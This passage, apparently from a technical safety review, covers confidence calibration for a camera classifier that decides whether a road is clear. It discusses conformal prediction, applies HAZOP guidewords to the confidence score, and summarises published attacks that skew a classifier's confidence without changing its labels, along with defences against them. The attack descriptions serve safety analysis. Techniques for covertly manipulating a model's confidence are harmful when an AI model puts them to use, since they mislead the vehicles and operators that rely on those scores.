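Untuned CLIP had an ECE of 4.4%, so for CoOp the repair mostly removed error that tuning had added. Temperature scaling made two of these three methods worse. On satellite images, adding the penalties to MaPLe reduced ECE from 11.7% to 7.5%, but accuracy on the new classes fell from 75.9% to 67.6%.

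*M-PFT*, also from 2026, pushes the class representations apart and ties each one to its original position. Averaged over nine tuning methods on CLIP, it reduced ECE on new classes from 6.0% to 3.9%, compared with 4.2% for Sharifdeen and colleagues' penalties. For MMRL, a tuning method that was already well calibrated, the earlier penalties raised ECE from 3.7% to 6.1%. On the classes used for tuning CLIP, however, the earlier penalties had a slightly lower average ECE than *M-PFT*. Both papers test their own method, and they share an author.

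### Conformal prediction makes a different promise

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 99%, instead of trying to make the score equal the probability of being right. In the camera example, the vehicle would keep its speed if the set were {clear} and slow down if the set contained both labels.

To build the sets, the engineer takes $n$ labelled calibration images and calculates $s_i = 1 - p$ for each one, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If $\alpha$ is the allowed rate of misses, the cut-off $\hat{s}$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these values. The set for a new image contains every label $y$ with $1 - p_y \le \hat{s}$. With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the cut-off is the 990th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at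 least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 gets one label, and one with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new one must be equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. The model doesn't need to be calibrated or even accurate, though a poor model will often return both labels. Exchangeability fails when night falls, and also when the images are successive video frames.

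If only the inputs shift, and the engineer knows the importance weights, a weighted version restores the guarantee. The cut-off for a new image $x$ is the smallest $s$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le s} w(x_i)}{\sum_{j} w(x_j) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

An image that was very rare in the old data has a large weight $w(x)$ in the denominator. If that weight's share of the total exceeds $\alpha$, no cut-off is high enough, so the set contains both labels and the vehicle slows. This is a safe way to fail, but it depends on an accurate weight. With estimated weights, the guarantee is only approximate.

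An adaptive version handles gradual drift by changing the target after each image:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers the target and makes later sets larger. When the target reaches zero, the set contains every label and can't miss, so the target can't fall much further. For a similar reason it can't rise far above 1. Adding up the steps over $N$ images therefore limits how far the miss rate can be from $\alpha$, whatever happens to the data. Starting from $\alpha = 0.01$ with $\gamma = 0.005$, the difference is at most $199/N$, which is 2 percentage points after 10,000 images and 0.2 after 100,000.

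The adaptive version needs the correct label soon after each prediction, so it suits a forecast that can be checked the next day. For the camera vehicle, the label showing that "clear" was wrong might come from a collision, which is too late.

All these guarantees hold only on average. If 90% of images come from daytime with a miss rate of 0.1%, and 10% come from night with a miss rate of 9%, the overall miss rate is 0.99%, within the promised 1%. The engineer can guarantee 99% coverage at night by calculating a separate cut-off from night images. This requires at least 99 night images. But no method can give useful sets with guaranteed coverage in every possible condition.

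The average miss rate also includes sets that contain both labels and so can't be wrong. If 90% of images get both labels, all the misses fall among the other 10%, so a 1% miss rate overall means that one in ten single labels is wrong. The vehicle acts only on the single labels, so the analyst still needs the error rate among those accepted outputs.

Calculating the cut-off for "obstructed" from obstructed roads alone gives a more useful guarantee, that at most 1% of obstructed roads will get the set {clear}. This guarantee still holds under label shift, because it depends on what obstructed roads look like and not on how common they are.

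### Choosing a method

| What the analyst knows about the shift | Method that fits | Claim it leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Ensemble of pretrained models, each scaled before averaging; for a single model, unrelated images in the calibration set | Any particular error rate in the new condition |
| Images will degrade in ways the engineer can imitate | Calibrator fitted on corrupted images | Calibration on clear images of new kinds of object |
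| The new condition will resemble several old ones with labelled data | Temperature predicted from the image | Calibration in a condition unlike all of them |
| Unfamiliar inputs look unfamiliar to the network | Density-aware calibration | Low confidence on inputs that the network mistakes for familiar ones |
| Only the mix of inputs changes, and unlabelled new images are available | Importance weighting, or weighted conformal sets | Calibration or coverage in each condition, or if correct labels change |
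| Only the class frequencies change | Correction of the odds if the new frequencies are known; otherwise, separate conformal cut-offs for each class | Anything about obstructions that look different |
| Conditions drift, and correct labels arrive quickly | Adaptive conformal sets | Coverage during any short period or in any one condition |
| The new condition is known, and labelled images are available | Refitting and testing on those images | Calibration in the next new condition |

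## Applying HAZOP guidewords to the confidence signal

Every recalibration method leaves some claim about the score unsupported, so the analyst still needs to know what the vehicle will do when the score is wrong. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way to find out. The method originated in the 1960s at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British chemical company, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), which applies it to the gate controls of a hydropower plant. The international standard IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, now sets out the procedure.

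### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP needs a team whose members know different aspects of the system, such as its design, operation and maintenance. The team starts with a description of what each part should do. It then combines each of that part's parameters with a list of guidewords, and each combination suggests a way the part could deviate from its intended behaviour. In a chemical plant, "more" and "pressure" suggest a pressure higher than intended. The team discusses what could cause the deviation, what it would lead to, and whether the existing protection is enough.

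| Term | Meaning | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Node | The part of the system under study | The link that carries the score from the classifier to the speed controller |
| Parameter | A property of that part | Confidence score |
| Guideword | A prompt for imagining a fault | More |
| Deviation | A departure from the intended behaviour | The score is higher than the accuracy of the labels |
| Cause | What could produce the deviation | The calibration set contains few night images |
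| Consequence | What the deviation could lead to | The vehicle keeps its speed towards an obstruction |
| Safeguard | Protection that the design already has | Emergency braking based on radar |
| Derived requirement | What the design must achieve as a result | At night, at most one accepted "clear" label in 1,000 is wrong |

The standard guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". "As well as" means something extra is present, "part of" means something is missing, and "other than" means something else has completely replaced what the designers intended.

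### Guidewords for perception and machine learning

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts these guidewords to cameras and radars that use machine learning. It drops "before" and "after" because it is concerned with what a vehicle's model of its surroundings contains, not the order in which the vehicle identified each item. The other guidewords describe errors in that model. "No" means the system misses something relevant, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a tree. "More" covers an aircraft system meant to find painted centre lines that also picked up the joins in the concrete. "Other than" covers a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

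They also added "intermittent", for an object that the system identifies, loses and identifies again, or keeps placing in different classes. Their example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the road.

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended the method, which they call HILLS, to the development of the model. They studied an underwater vehicle that finds its dock by camera, and worked on three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the network. On the lifecycle level, the nodes are steps such as data collection, labelling and deployment. "More" and "less" refer there to amounts of data, and "part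 of" to an incomplete definition or setting. They added five words:

- "wrong", for a wrong setting or value
- "invalid", for data that may conflict with other components
- "incomplete", for data with gaps
- "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered
- "incapable", for data that nobody can label

Neither set treats the confidence score as a parameter. Molloy and McDermid mention that a model may report 93% certainty that an object is a pedestrian, and warn that such figures are usually not statistically robust, but their guidewords apply to objects in the scene. Qi and colleagues don't analyse the score either, but one safeguard in their worksheets, "maximum safe distance maintained if uncertain", works only if the vehicle can detect when it is uncertain. The worksheet excerpts in the paper have no row for a vehicle that is certain but wrong.

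SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, has a shorter list of guidewords for data, consisting of "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies SHARD to a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Molloy and McDermid rejected SHARD for camera images because it implicitly assumes simple data, such as single numbers. A confidence score is a single number, so that objection doesn't apply here. But SHARD would group overconfident, underconfident, reversed and constant scores under "value", although they have different causes and effects. The longer HAZOP list separates most of them.

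### A table for the confidence score

A brief search found no published guidewords for confidence, so the table below applies the standard HAZOP guidewords to it as a new parameter. The table also adds "stuck", which engineers use to describe a sensor that always gives the same reading. It lists only accidental causes, but an attacker could produce several of the same deviations on purpose.

| Guideword and deviation | Intended behaviour | Possible cause | Way of detecting it | Derived requirement |
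|---|---|---|---|---|
| No: score missing or invalid | Every label has a score from 0 to 1 | Software crash, or a calculation with no valid result | Range check and time limit for each score | Fallback whenever no valid score arrives in time |
| More: overconfident | Accepted labels are wrong no more often than the design allows | Distribution shift | Count of errors above the threshold in each condition | Upper limit on wrong accepted "clear" labels in each condition |
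| Less: underconfident | The vehicle uses the fallback only when it needs to | Temperature too high, or a new model with cautious scores | Accuracy of the rejected labels | Upper limit on needless fallbacks, and on obstructed roads where the vehicle slows but should brake |
| Reverse: wrong labels score higher than right ones | Right labels score higher | Code that reports the share of the other class; a new kind of obstruction that resembles an empty road | Comparison of scores for right and wrong labels in each condition | Minimum ranking performance in each condition |
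| Part of: score covers the label but not the position | The score covers everything the vehicle acts on | Separate outputs for label and position, with a score only for the label | Comparison of scores with position errors | Separate error limit for position |
| As well as: score depends on an irrelevant feature | Only evidence about the road affects the score | Training data in which a feature, such as a certain lamp colour, occurs only on easy roads | Tests that change the feature and leave the road unchanged | Upper limit on the change in score |
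| Other than: scale changed by a model update | A score of 0.9 implies the same accuracy as before | New model with the old threshold | Old and new scores for the same labelled images | New threshold test before every release |
| Early: score or calibrator in use too soon | The score describes a usable image, and the calibrator fits the installed model | Score sent before the camera adjusts to daylight after a tunnel; new calibrator installed before the new model | Exposure check and version check | Fallback until both checks pass |
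| Late: score or calibrator out of date | The score describes the current image, and the calibrator fits current conditions | Processing delay; calibrator fitted before a change of lens | Time stamp on each score and date on each calibrator | Maximum age for both |
| Stuck: always near 1 | The score varies with the difficulty of the image | Extreme logits for every input | Spread of recent scores, and ranking on labelled images | No use of the score until it passes a ranking test |

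For the guideword "no", the effect of an invalid confidence score can depend on how the code writes the threshold test. A calculation without a valid result, such as zero divided by zero, often returns "not a number", and in most programming languages, testing whether this value is larger or smaller than another number returns false. A program that slows the vehicle when the score is below 0.9 therefore won't slow it for an invalid score, but a program that holds the speed only when the score is at least 0.9, and otherwise slows, will. The two programs behave identically for every valid score, so tests that use only valid scores would not reveal the difference.

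The "part of" row doesn't apply yet because the camera described so far only labels the road. It would apply if a later version reported "obstructed, 40 metres ahead" with a score of 0.97. That score might cover only the label and not the distance, so the vehicle could brake as if the obstruction were 40 metres away when it is only 25.

For "other than", suppose engineers divide the camera's logits by a temperature of 2, and an update accidentally leaves this step out. An image with logits of 3.1 and 0.9 now scores 0.90 instead of 0.75. The vehicle now holds its speed instead of slowing, although the network's weights and the threshold have not changed.

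Timing errors are easy to underrate. When Stefanakos and colleagues studied the mammography robot, they found that many hazards came from timing mismatches, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, rather than from failed components. If a delayed confidence score takes half a second to arrive, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

"Stuck" has a well-documented example. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small on-device language model that Apple offers app developers. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8%, yet 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence score only about 47% of the time, counting ties as half, slightly worse than chance. On the same measure, three similar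 models from other companies scored between 47% and 52%, so switching to one of them would not have helped much.

A stuck score contains almost no information about which answers are right, so no temperature or threshold can repair it. Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot wrong answers from 15 features that a user can see, such as length, readability and hedging, and it did little better than chance. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed worked much better. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, this method ranked the right answer higher in 75% of pairs on general knowledge and 79% on arithmetic problems. The requirement in the table is therefore to stop using a stuck score instead of recalibrating it.

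The vehicle can detect some of these deviations while driving. It can check for missing scores, old time stamps, mismatched versions and scores that never vary. Overconfidence and reversed ranking normally show up only when someone compares scores with correct labels, which the vehicle doesn't have on the road. For these two, the design depends on earlier tests and on safeguards that don't use the score.

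SHARD's guideword "commission", an output when there should be none, suggests another row. For example, the classifier still produces a label when mud covers the lens. A separate check that the image shows a road would handle this better than any adjustment to the confidence score.

### Consequences when a threshold uses the score

The same deviation can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the label and the road. The table shows what happens when an error moves the score across the 0.9 threshold.

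| Label and actual road | Score wrongly above 0.9 | Score wrongly below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear", road obstructed | Missed fallback: the vehicle keeps its speed | The vehicle slows, which helps |
| "Clear", road clear | No harm | Needless fallback: the vehicle slows |
| "Obstructed", road obstructed | No harm: the vehicle brakes | The vehicle slows when it should brake |
| "Obstructed", road clear | Needless braking | The vehicle slows, which is milder than braking |

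A missed fallback can lead directly to a collision, while a needless one mostly causes delay. The consequences of a needless fallback depend on the situation, so Molloy and McDermid's worksheets list motorways, other main roads and urban streets separately. A vehicle that slows for no visible reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. The worksheets also include the case of a driver who loses trust in a system after too many false alarms and ignores it.

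The third line of the table shows that underconfidence isn't always on the safe side. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and a fallen tree is 50 metres ahead. If the camera's "obstructed" label passes the threshold, the vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after about 33 metres. If the score is too low, the vehicle uses the fallback and slows at, say, 2 metres per second squared. Its speed at the tree is then

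$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 50} \approx 14 \text{ metres per second,}$$

or about 50 kilometres per hour. The classifier was right, and the vehicle still hits the tree. A simple derived requirement is to give the two labels different thresholds, so that the vehicle brakes for "obstructed" at a much lower score than it needs to hold its speed for "clear". The cost is more needless braking, which is a reason to count both kinds of error before choosing the numbers.

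Molloy and McDermid's guideword "intermittent" also applies here. If scores for successive images are 0.91, 0.88 and 0.92, the vehicle switches between holding its speed and slowing. A controller that cancels the fallback after a single accepted "clear" label would repeat the mistake of the Uber software, which discarded its earlier evidence each time it changed an object's classification. The team could require a run of accepted "clear" labels before the vehicle speeds up again. The run has to be long, because the same error can affect several images in a row.

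### Consequences when sensor fusion uses the score

Sensor fusion has no threshold between the individual score and the result, so even a small error in a score carries through. Suppose the camera reports "clear" with a score of 0.99 and the radar reports "obstructed" with a score of 0.90. If clear and obstructed roads are equally common and the two sensors err independently, the odds that the road is clear are

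$$\frac{0.99}{0.01} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} = 99 \times \frac{1}{9} = 11,$$

which gives a probability of 11/12, or 0.92. If "clear" labels with this score are actually right only 80% of the time, the correct odds are

$$\frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} = 4 \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.44,$$

and the probability is 0.31. A vehicle that holds its speed when the fused probability reaches 0.9 would drive on, although the road is more likely obstructed than clear.

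The error is so large because fusion multiplies odds, and odds change very quickly near 1. Lowering the camera's score from 0.99 to 0.80 divides its odds by about 25, while an equal reduction from 0.79 to 0.60 divides them by only 2.5. The fused probability reaches 0.9 against this radar reading only if the camera's odds are at least 81 to 1, which requires an accuracy of 0.988. An accuracy of 0.98 would be too low, and few test sets are large enough to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99 in a single condition.

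Underconfidence can be as dangerous as overconfidence in fusion. Suppose the camera's 0.99 is correct, but the radar is right 99% of the time when it reports 0.90. The correct odds are 99 to 99, or a probability of 0.5, but the vehicle still calculates 0.92. The radar's understated score leads the vehicle to discount a warning it should take seriously. The team therefore has to limit "more" and "less" equally for every sensor used in fusion.

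The software also needs a rule for missing scores. If the camera gives no valid score, the software can treat the camera's evidence as even odds. The result then depends only on the radar's reading, which gives a probability of 0.10 that the road is clear. If the software instead reuses the camera's last valid score, the deviation changes from "no" to "late", and the probability is 0.92 again.

Calibrating each sensor is not enough if the sensors fail together. Molloy and McDermid warn that perception systems are so interconnected that many failures may share a cause, and they leave this problem to further work. Suppose two cameras behind the same windscreen each report "clear" with a correct score of 0.9. If they err independently, the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. If dirt on the glass makes them err on exactly the same images, the second camera adds no information and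 the probability stays at 0.9, so the real error rate is 10% rather than the calculated rate of about 1.2%. The worksheet needs a row for the independence assumption, because applying the guidewords to a single score would not reveal it.

### Consequences when a person reads the score

A company that runs such vehicles might show the camera's label and score to a remote operator, who decides whether to drive on. The consequence of a wrong score then depends on whether the operator notices it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first choice, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

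Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. The overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice more often (41%, compared with 28% in the calibrated group), and the underconfident AI led them to reject right advice more often (83%, compared with 73%). Advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. Each deviation therefore removed roughly 40% of the benefit, although the confidence scores were only 10 points off on average.

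A HAZOP team that enters "warn the operator" as a safeguard against "more" should not count on it to restore good decisions. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each group how its AI was calibrated and gave feedback on ten practice tasks. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, people accepted wrong advice less often (32% instead of 41%), but they also rejected more right advice (80% instead of 73%), and their gain in accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the unwarned group. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its scores.

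Longer practice has given better results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence to judge whether it was right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. The table shows their accuracy at the start and end.

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
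| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for scores that were too high or too low, but had much more trouble with reversed scores. In the group shown reversed scores, 44% of people had not learned the pattern by the later trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right from wrong answers well enough for an ideal observer to judge 97% of them correctly, and feedback was always immediate. A remote operator who tells a vehicle to wait, by contrast, may never learn whether the road was clear. Learning can also create a hazard, because an operator who has learned that a score of 0.9 means about a 70% chance of being correct will probably keep discounting it after an update makes the scores accurate. The requirement for "other than" in the table of deviations should therefore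 include telling operators about the change and giving them new practice.

The team can also ask whether the operator needs to see the score. In ten experiments on checking facts, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and selected evidence. For the remote operator, the equivalent would be the camera image and the radar reading without the label. The participants were checking sentences at a desk, so the finding needs testing with people who have only seconds to decide.

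### Burton's row on unreliable confidence

Burton includes confidence in a table of failures for a system that recognises pedestrians. The table follows a method similar to failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways a component can fail instead of from guidewords. Its row for "unreliable confidence values" gives uncalibrated softmax values as the cause and temperature scaling as the remedy during design. The entry for measures during operation is "N/A".

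Temperature scaling would be far too little on its own. It addresses only two of the ten deviations in the guideword table, "more" and "less", and does so reliably only if the error is similar in all conditions and the later data resemble the calibration set. It can't supply a missing score, correct a reversed ranking or make a stuck score informative. The operation column is also empty, so the vehicle has no other protection when the calibration fails.

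Such a measure probably exists even though the entry is blank. Burton calls the table an excerpt, and elsewhere in the paper lists several measures for use during operation, including detectors for unfamiliar inputs, plausibility checks, comparison with radar and lower speeds in some weather. The table lists comparison with other sensors as a remedy for missed pedestrians, and detection of unfamiliar inputs as a remedy for false alarms under distribution shift. Both could also limit the harm from a wrong confidence score.

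For the camera, the analyst could fill the gap with a rule that the vehicle slows whenever the radar reports an object and the camera reports "clear", whatever the camera's score. Burton judges such measures by diagnostic coverage, which here would be the share of accepted but wrong "clear" labels for which the radar reports an object. The remaining errors would still need a remedy in the design. Burton says more generally that the design has to prevent more of the errors where no effective measure exists during operation.

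A detector for unfamiliar images also produces a score that is compared with a threshold. Like the confidence signal, this score can be missing, too high, out of date or stuck, so analysts need to apply the guidewords to it separately.

### Limits of the method

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) acknowledges that the result of a HAZOP depends heavily on the people who carry it out. Qi and colleagues add that experts may choose different guidewords for the same problem, which makes worksheets hard to compare. Even specialists make mistakes in such long tables. One of Molloy and McDermid's worksheets for automatic emergency braking gives braking too early as the consequence of a radar overstating the distance to the vehicle ahead, but another lists the same error as a cause of braking too late. The second is right, because a vehicle with less room than its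 radar indicates will start braking too late, and a team that copied the first would treat a collision hazard as a nuisance.

Applying ten guidewords to two labels, five conditions and three users of the score (threshold, fusion and operator) gives 300 worksheet rows for one camera. Molloy and McDermid recommend describing the system at a suitable level of detail and noting when a guideword only repeats an earlier result. This keeps the worksheet manageable, but each row still covers only one deviation. If the camera and the radar can each deviate in ten ways, there are another 100 pairs, and an overconfident camera with an underconfident radar is worse than either alone.

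A worksheet also describes only one version of the design. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that the analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design studied. A machine-learning model can change each time it is retrained, so the team should list the entries that depend on the model's behaviour and review them after each update.

A HAZOP worksheet can establish that an overconfident score leads to a missed fallback, but not how often this happens. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) therefore uses HAZOP to find the hazards, and it uses fault trees, which show how component failures combine, for the quantitative analysis. Qi and colleagues sketch a network of conditional probabilities that links causes, threats and remedies. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they consider using the network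 in practice an open challenge.

HAZOP identifies departures from what the designers intended, but a machine-learning component can also be hazardous when it works as intended. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) includes this possibility in its classification. If the camera's scores are perfectly calibrated and the threshold is 0.9, up to one accepted label in ten can be wrong. None of the guidewords would reveal this, because the score is behaving as intended. The team has to check that the threshold is acceptable before it starts on the deviations.

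## Deliberate manipulation of confidence by an attacker

Someone who can alter the camera's images can cause some of the deviations in the HAZOP table, such as overconfidence, without changing any labels. Suppose the classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 images, and the vehicle slows when a label's confidence score is below 0.9. Ninety of the wrong labels score below 0.9, so the vehicle acts on only ten. An attacker then alters those 90 images slightly, raising their scores above 0.9 while leaving their labels the same. Accuracy is still 99%, but the vehicle now acts on all 100 wrong labels. Someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack, because accuracy doesn't depend on the scores.

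An attack on a model's confidence can use smaller changes to an image than an ordinary adversarial attack, which has to push the image across the boundary between two classes to produce a wrong label.

### Reversing the ranking without changing a label

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed that an attacker can manipulate the confidence of networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Their attack lowers a network's confidence when its label is right and raises it when its label is wrong. The attack rejects any change that would alter the label, so accuracy stays the same.

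The measure of damage was the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over every share of outputs that a threshold could accept. In one set of tests, the attacker saw only the network's labels and used ten other networks as stand-ins. The attack changed each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, little more than one step in an ordinary image file. For a ResNet-50, the average error rate rose from 7.0% to 43.7%, while accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

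An ensemble of five ResNet-50s resisted the attack better, but its error rate still rose from 6.4% to 27.9%. Dropout hardly helped, as MobileNetV2's error rate rose to 21.3% with it and 23.7% without it. When the attacker had full knowledge of another network, EfficientNet-B0, almost all of the highest-scoring 20% of labels were wrong.

The attacker needs to know which labels are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness. They suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or raising confidence in one chosen label. The second option is more worrying for the camera, because an attacker could raise the score of every "clear" label without knowing which roads were obstructed.

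### Four kinds of calibration attack

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four attacks that change the score and leave the label alone:

| Attack | Aim | Effect on the camera vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lower every score | It slows needlessly, or slows when it should brake |
| Overconfidence | Raise every score | It acts on wrong "clear" labels |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower the scores of right labels and raise those of wrong ones | It slows on clear roads and keeps its speed on obstructed roads labelled "clear" |
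| Random confidence | Move each score to a random value | The threshold no longer separates right labels from wrong ones |

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), each fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (everyday objects), and images of German traffic signs. In the main tests, the attacker could submit altered images and read the resulting scores but knew nothing about the network's weights. In other tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The table shows ECE in the main tests.

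| Network and images | Accuracy | Before attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 12.4% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 3.5% | 36.1% | 2.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 2.9% | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4% | 57.2% | 4.3% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
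| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 13.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 2.9% | 51.9% | 45.4% |

In theory, maximum miscalibration could do even more damage. If accuracy is $q$ and there are $K$ classes, the attack would ideally give every wrong label a score of 1 and every right label a score of $1/K$, so that

$$\text{ECE} = (1-q) \times 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

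For a two-class camera with 99% accuracy, the limit is about 0.5. The measured values are below the theoretical limits because the researchers capped the number of attempts.

Ranking the four attacks by ECE would put them in the wrong order for a design with a threshold. The overconfidence attack is the most dangerous to such a design, yet it looks almost harmless in the table and reduced ECE in four of the six rows. Obadinma and colleagues explain that raising the scores of an accurate model can't add much calibration error. On traffic signs, the attack raised the ResNet-50's average confidence to 99.8%. At that average, at most 2% of the labels can score below 0.9, but 2.8% of the labels were wrong, so some wrong labels must have passed a threshold of 0.9.

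Raising a score takes more effort than lowering it. For traffic signs with scores near 90%, lowering the ResNet-50's score by ten points took an average of 12 submissions, and raising it took 99. An attacker who can query the model freely can still make that many.

Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial attacks were less reliable against attacks on confidence. Obadinma and colleagues paired attacked images of traffic signs with unaltered ones and measured how often a detector gave the attacked image the higher suspicion score. One detector did so in 99.1% of pairs for an ordinary attack, but in only 50.4%, about chance, for the overconfidence attack. The same detector reached 99.0% against a fully informed attacker using a different method, so a good result against one method does not establish protection against another.

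They also tested whether underconfidence attacks built for the ViT would work on an ensemble of the ViT and a ResNet-50. The ensemble's ECE rose from 2.8% to 9.1% when the attacker used only the ViT's scores, and to 4.8% when the attacker had full knowledge of the ViT. In the second case, average confidence fell from 92% to 64%. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen below 70%. An attack that preserves one network's labels may change another's, and in this case accuracy monitoring would have revealed the attack.

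### How the defences fared

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against maximum miscalibration. The table shows the ResNet-50's ECE after the attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Recalibration with a smooth curve (splines) | 68.1% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial training | 43.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
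| Training on calibration attacks | 50.4% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Adjusting outputs to mislead the attacker | 22.5% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Compression scaling | 21.8% | 6.5% | 9.7% |

Temperature scaling gave almost no protection. Compression scaling, the researchers' own method, did best on two of the three collections, but it works by moving low scores into a higher range. They justify this by noting that attacks on accurate models harm calibration most when they lower scores. The method can't distinguish a score that an attacker lowered from one that was low for a good reason, so it could push doubtful "clear" labels above a fixed threshold of 0.9. Misleading the attacker also has a narrow use, since it targets attackers who submit images and read the scores.

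Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors, has been the standard defence against wrong labels. Its effect on confidence is mixed. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compared networks with and without it, using four attacks that change confidence but not labels:

| Images and training | ECE before attack | ECE under the worst attack |
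|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |

The attacks added much less calibration error to the adversarially trained networks, but those networks were less well calibrated to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was less well calibrated before any attack than the ordinary network was after being attacked. An attack that raised the adversarially trained network's scores cut its ECE to 11.9%, so its original error was mostly underconfidence.

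*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained counterparts and found that the adversarially trained ones were less confident in their wrong predictions, even on unaltered images. The paper measures overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong predictions, so a network can improve on this measure by lowering its confidence in all predictions. On images made with a type of attack not used in training, the adversarially trained networks' confidence scores distinguished right from wrong predictions about as poorly as those of ordinary networks.

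Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. Their figures for a fully informed attacker are slightly more favourable to it. With changes of up to 0.0005, EfficientNet-B0's average error rate among accepted outputs rose to 14.5% with adversarial training and 29.2% without it. With changes ten times as large, adversarial training no longer helped, and the rates were 57.0% with it and 55.3% without it.

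Adversarial training mainly corrects confident errors. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, therefore also train on images that the network labels correctly but with very low confidence. In one example, a tiny change to a photograph of a Samoyed lowers the network's confidence from 40.1% to 2.3% while the label stays correct. On a ResNet-18, their attack pushed average confidence 69 percentage points below accuracy. They report that networks trained in both ways resisted this attack and kept the usual protection against wrong labels. Two earlier defences that lower confidence on altered images made networks more vulnerable to the attack.

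The evidence for the combined method is thin. It comes from graphs for one small network on CIFAR-10, and the paper's comparison tables are empty. Obadinma and colleagues found that, on all three datasets they tested, training only on images altered to change the model's confidence worked less well than ordinary adversarial training.

### What a certificate covers

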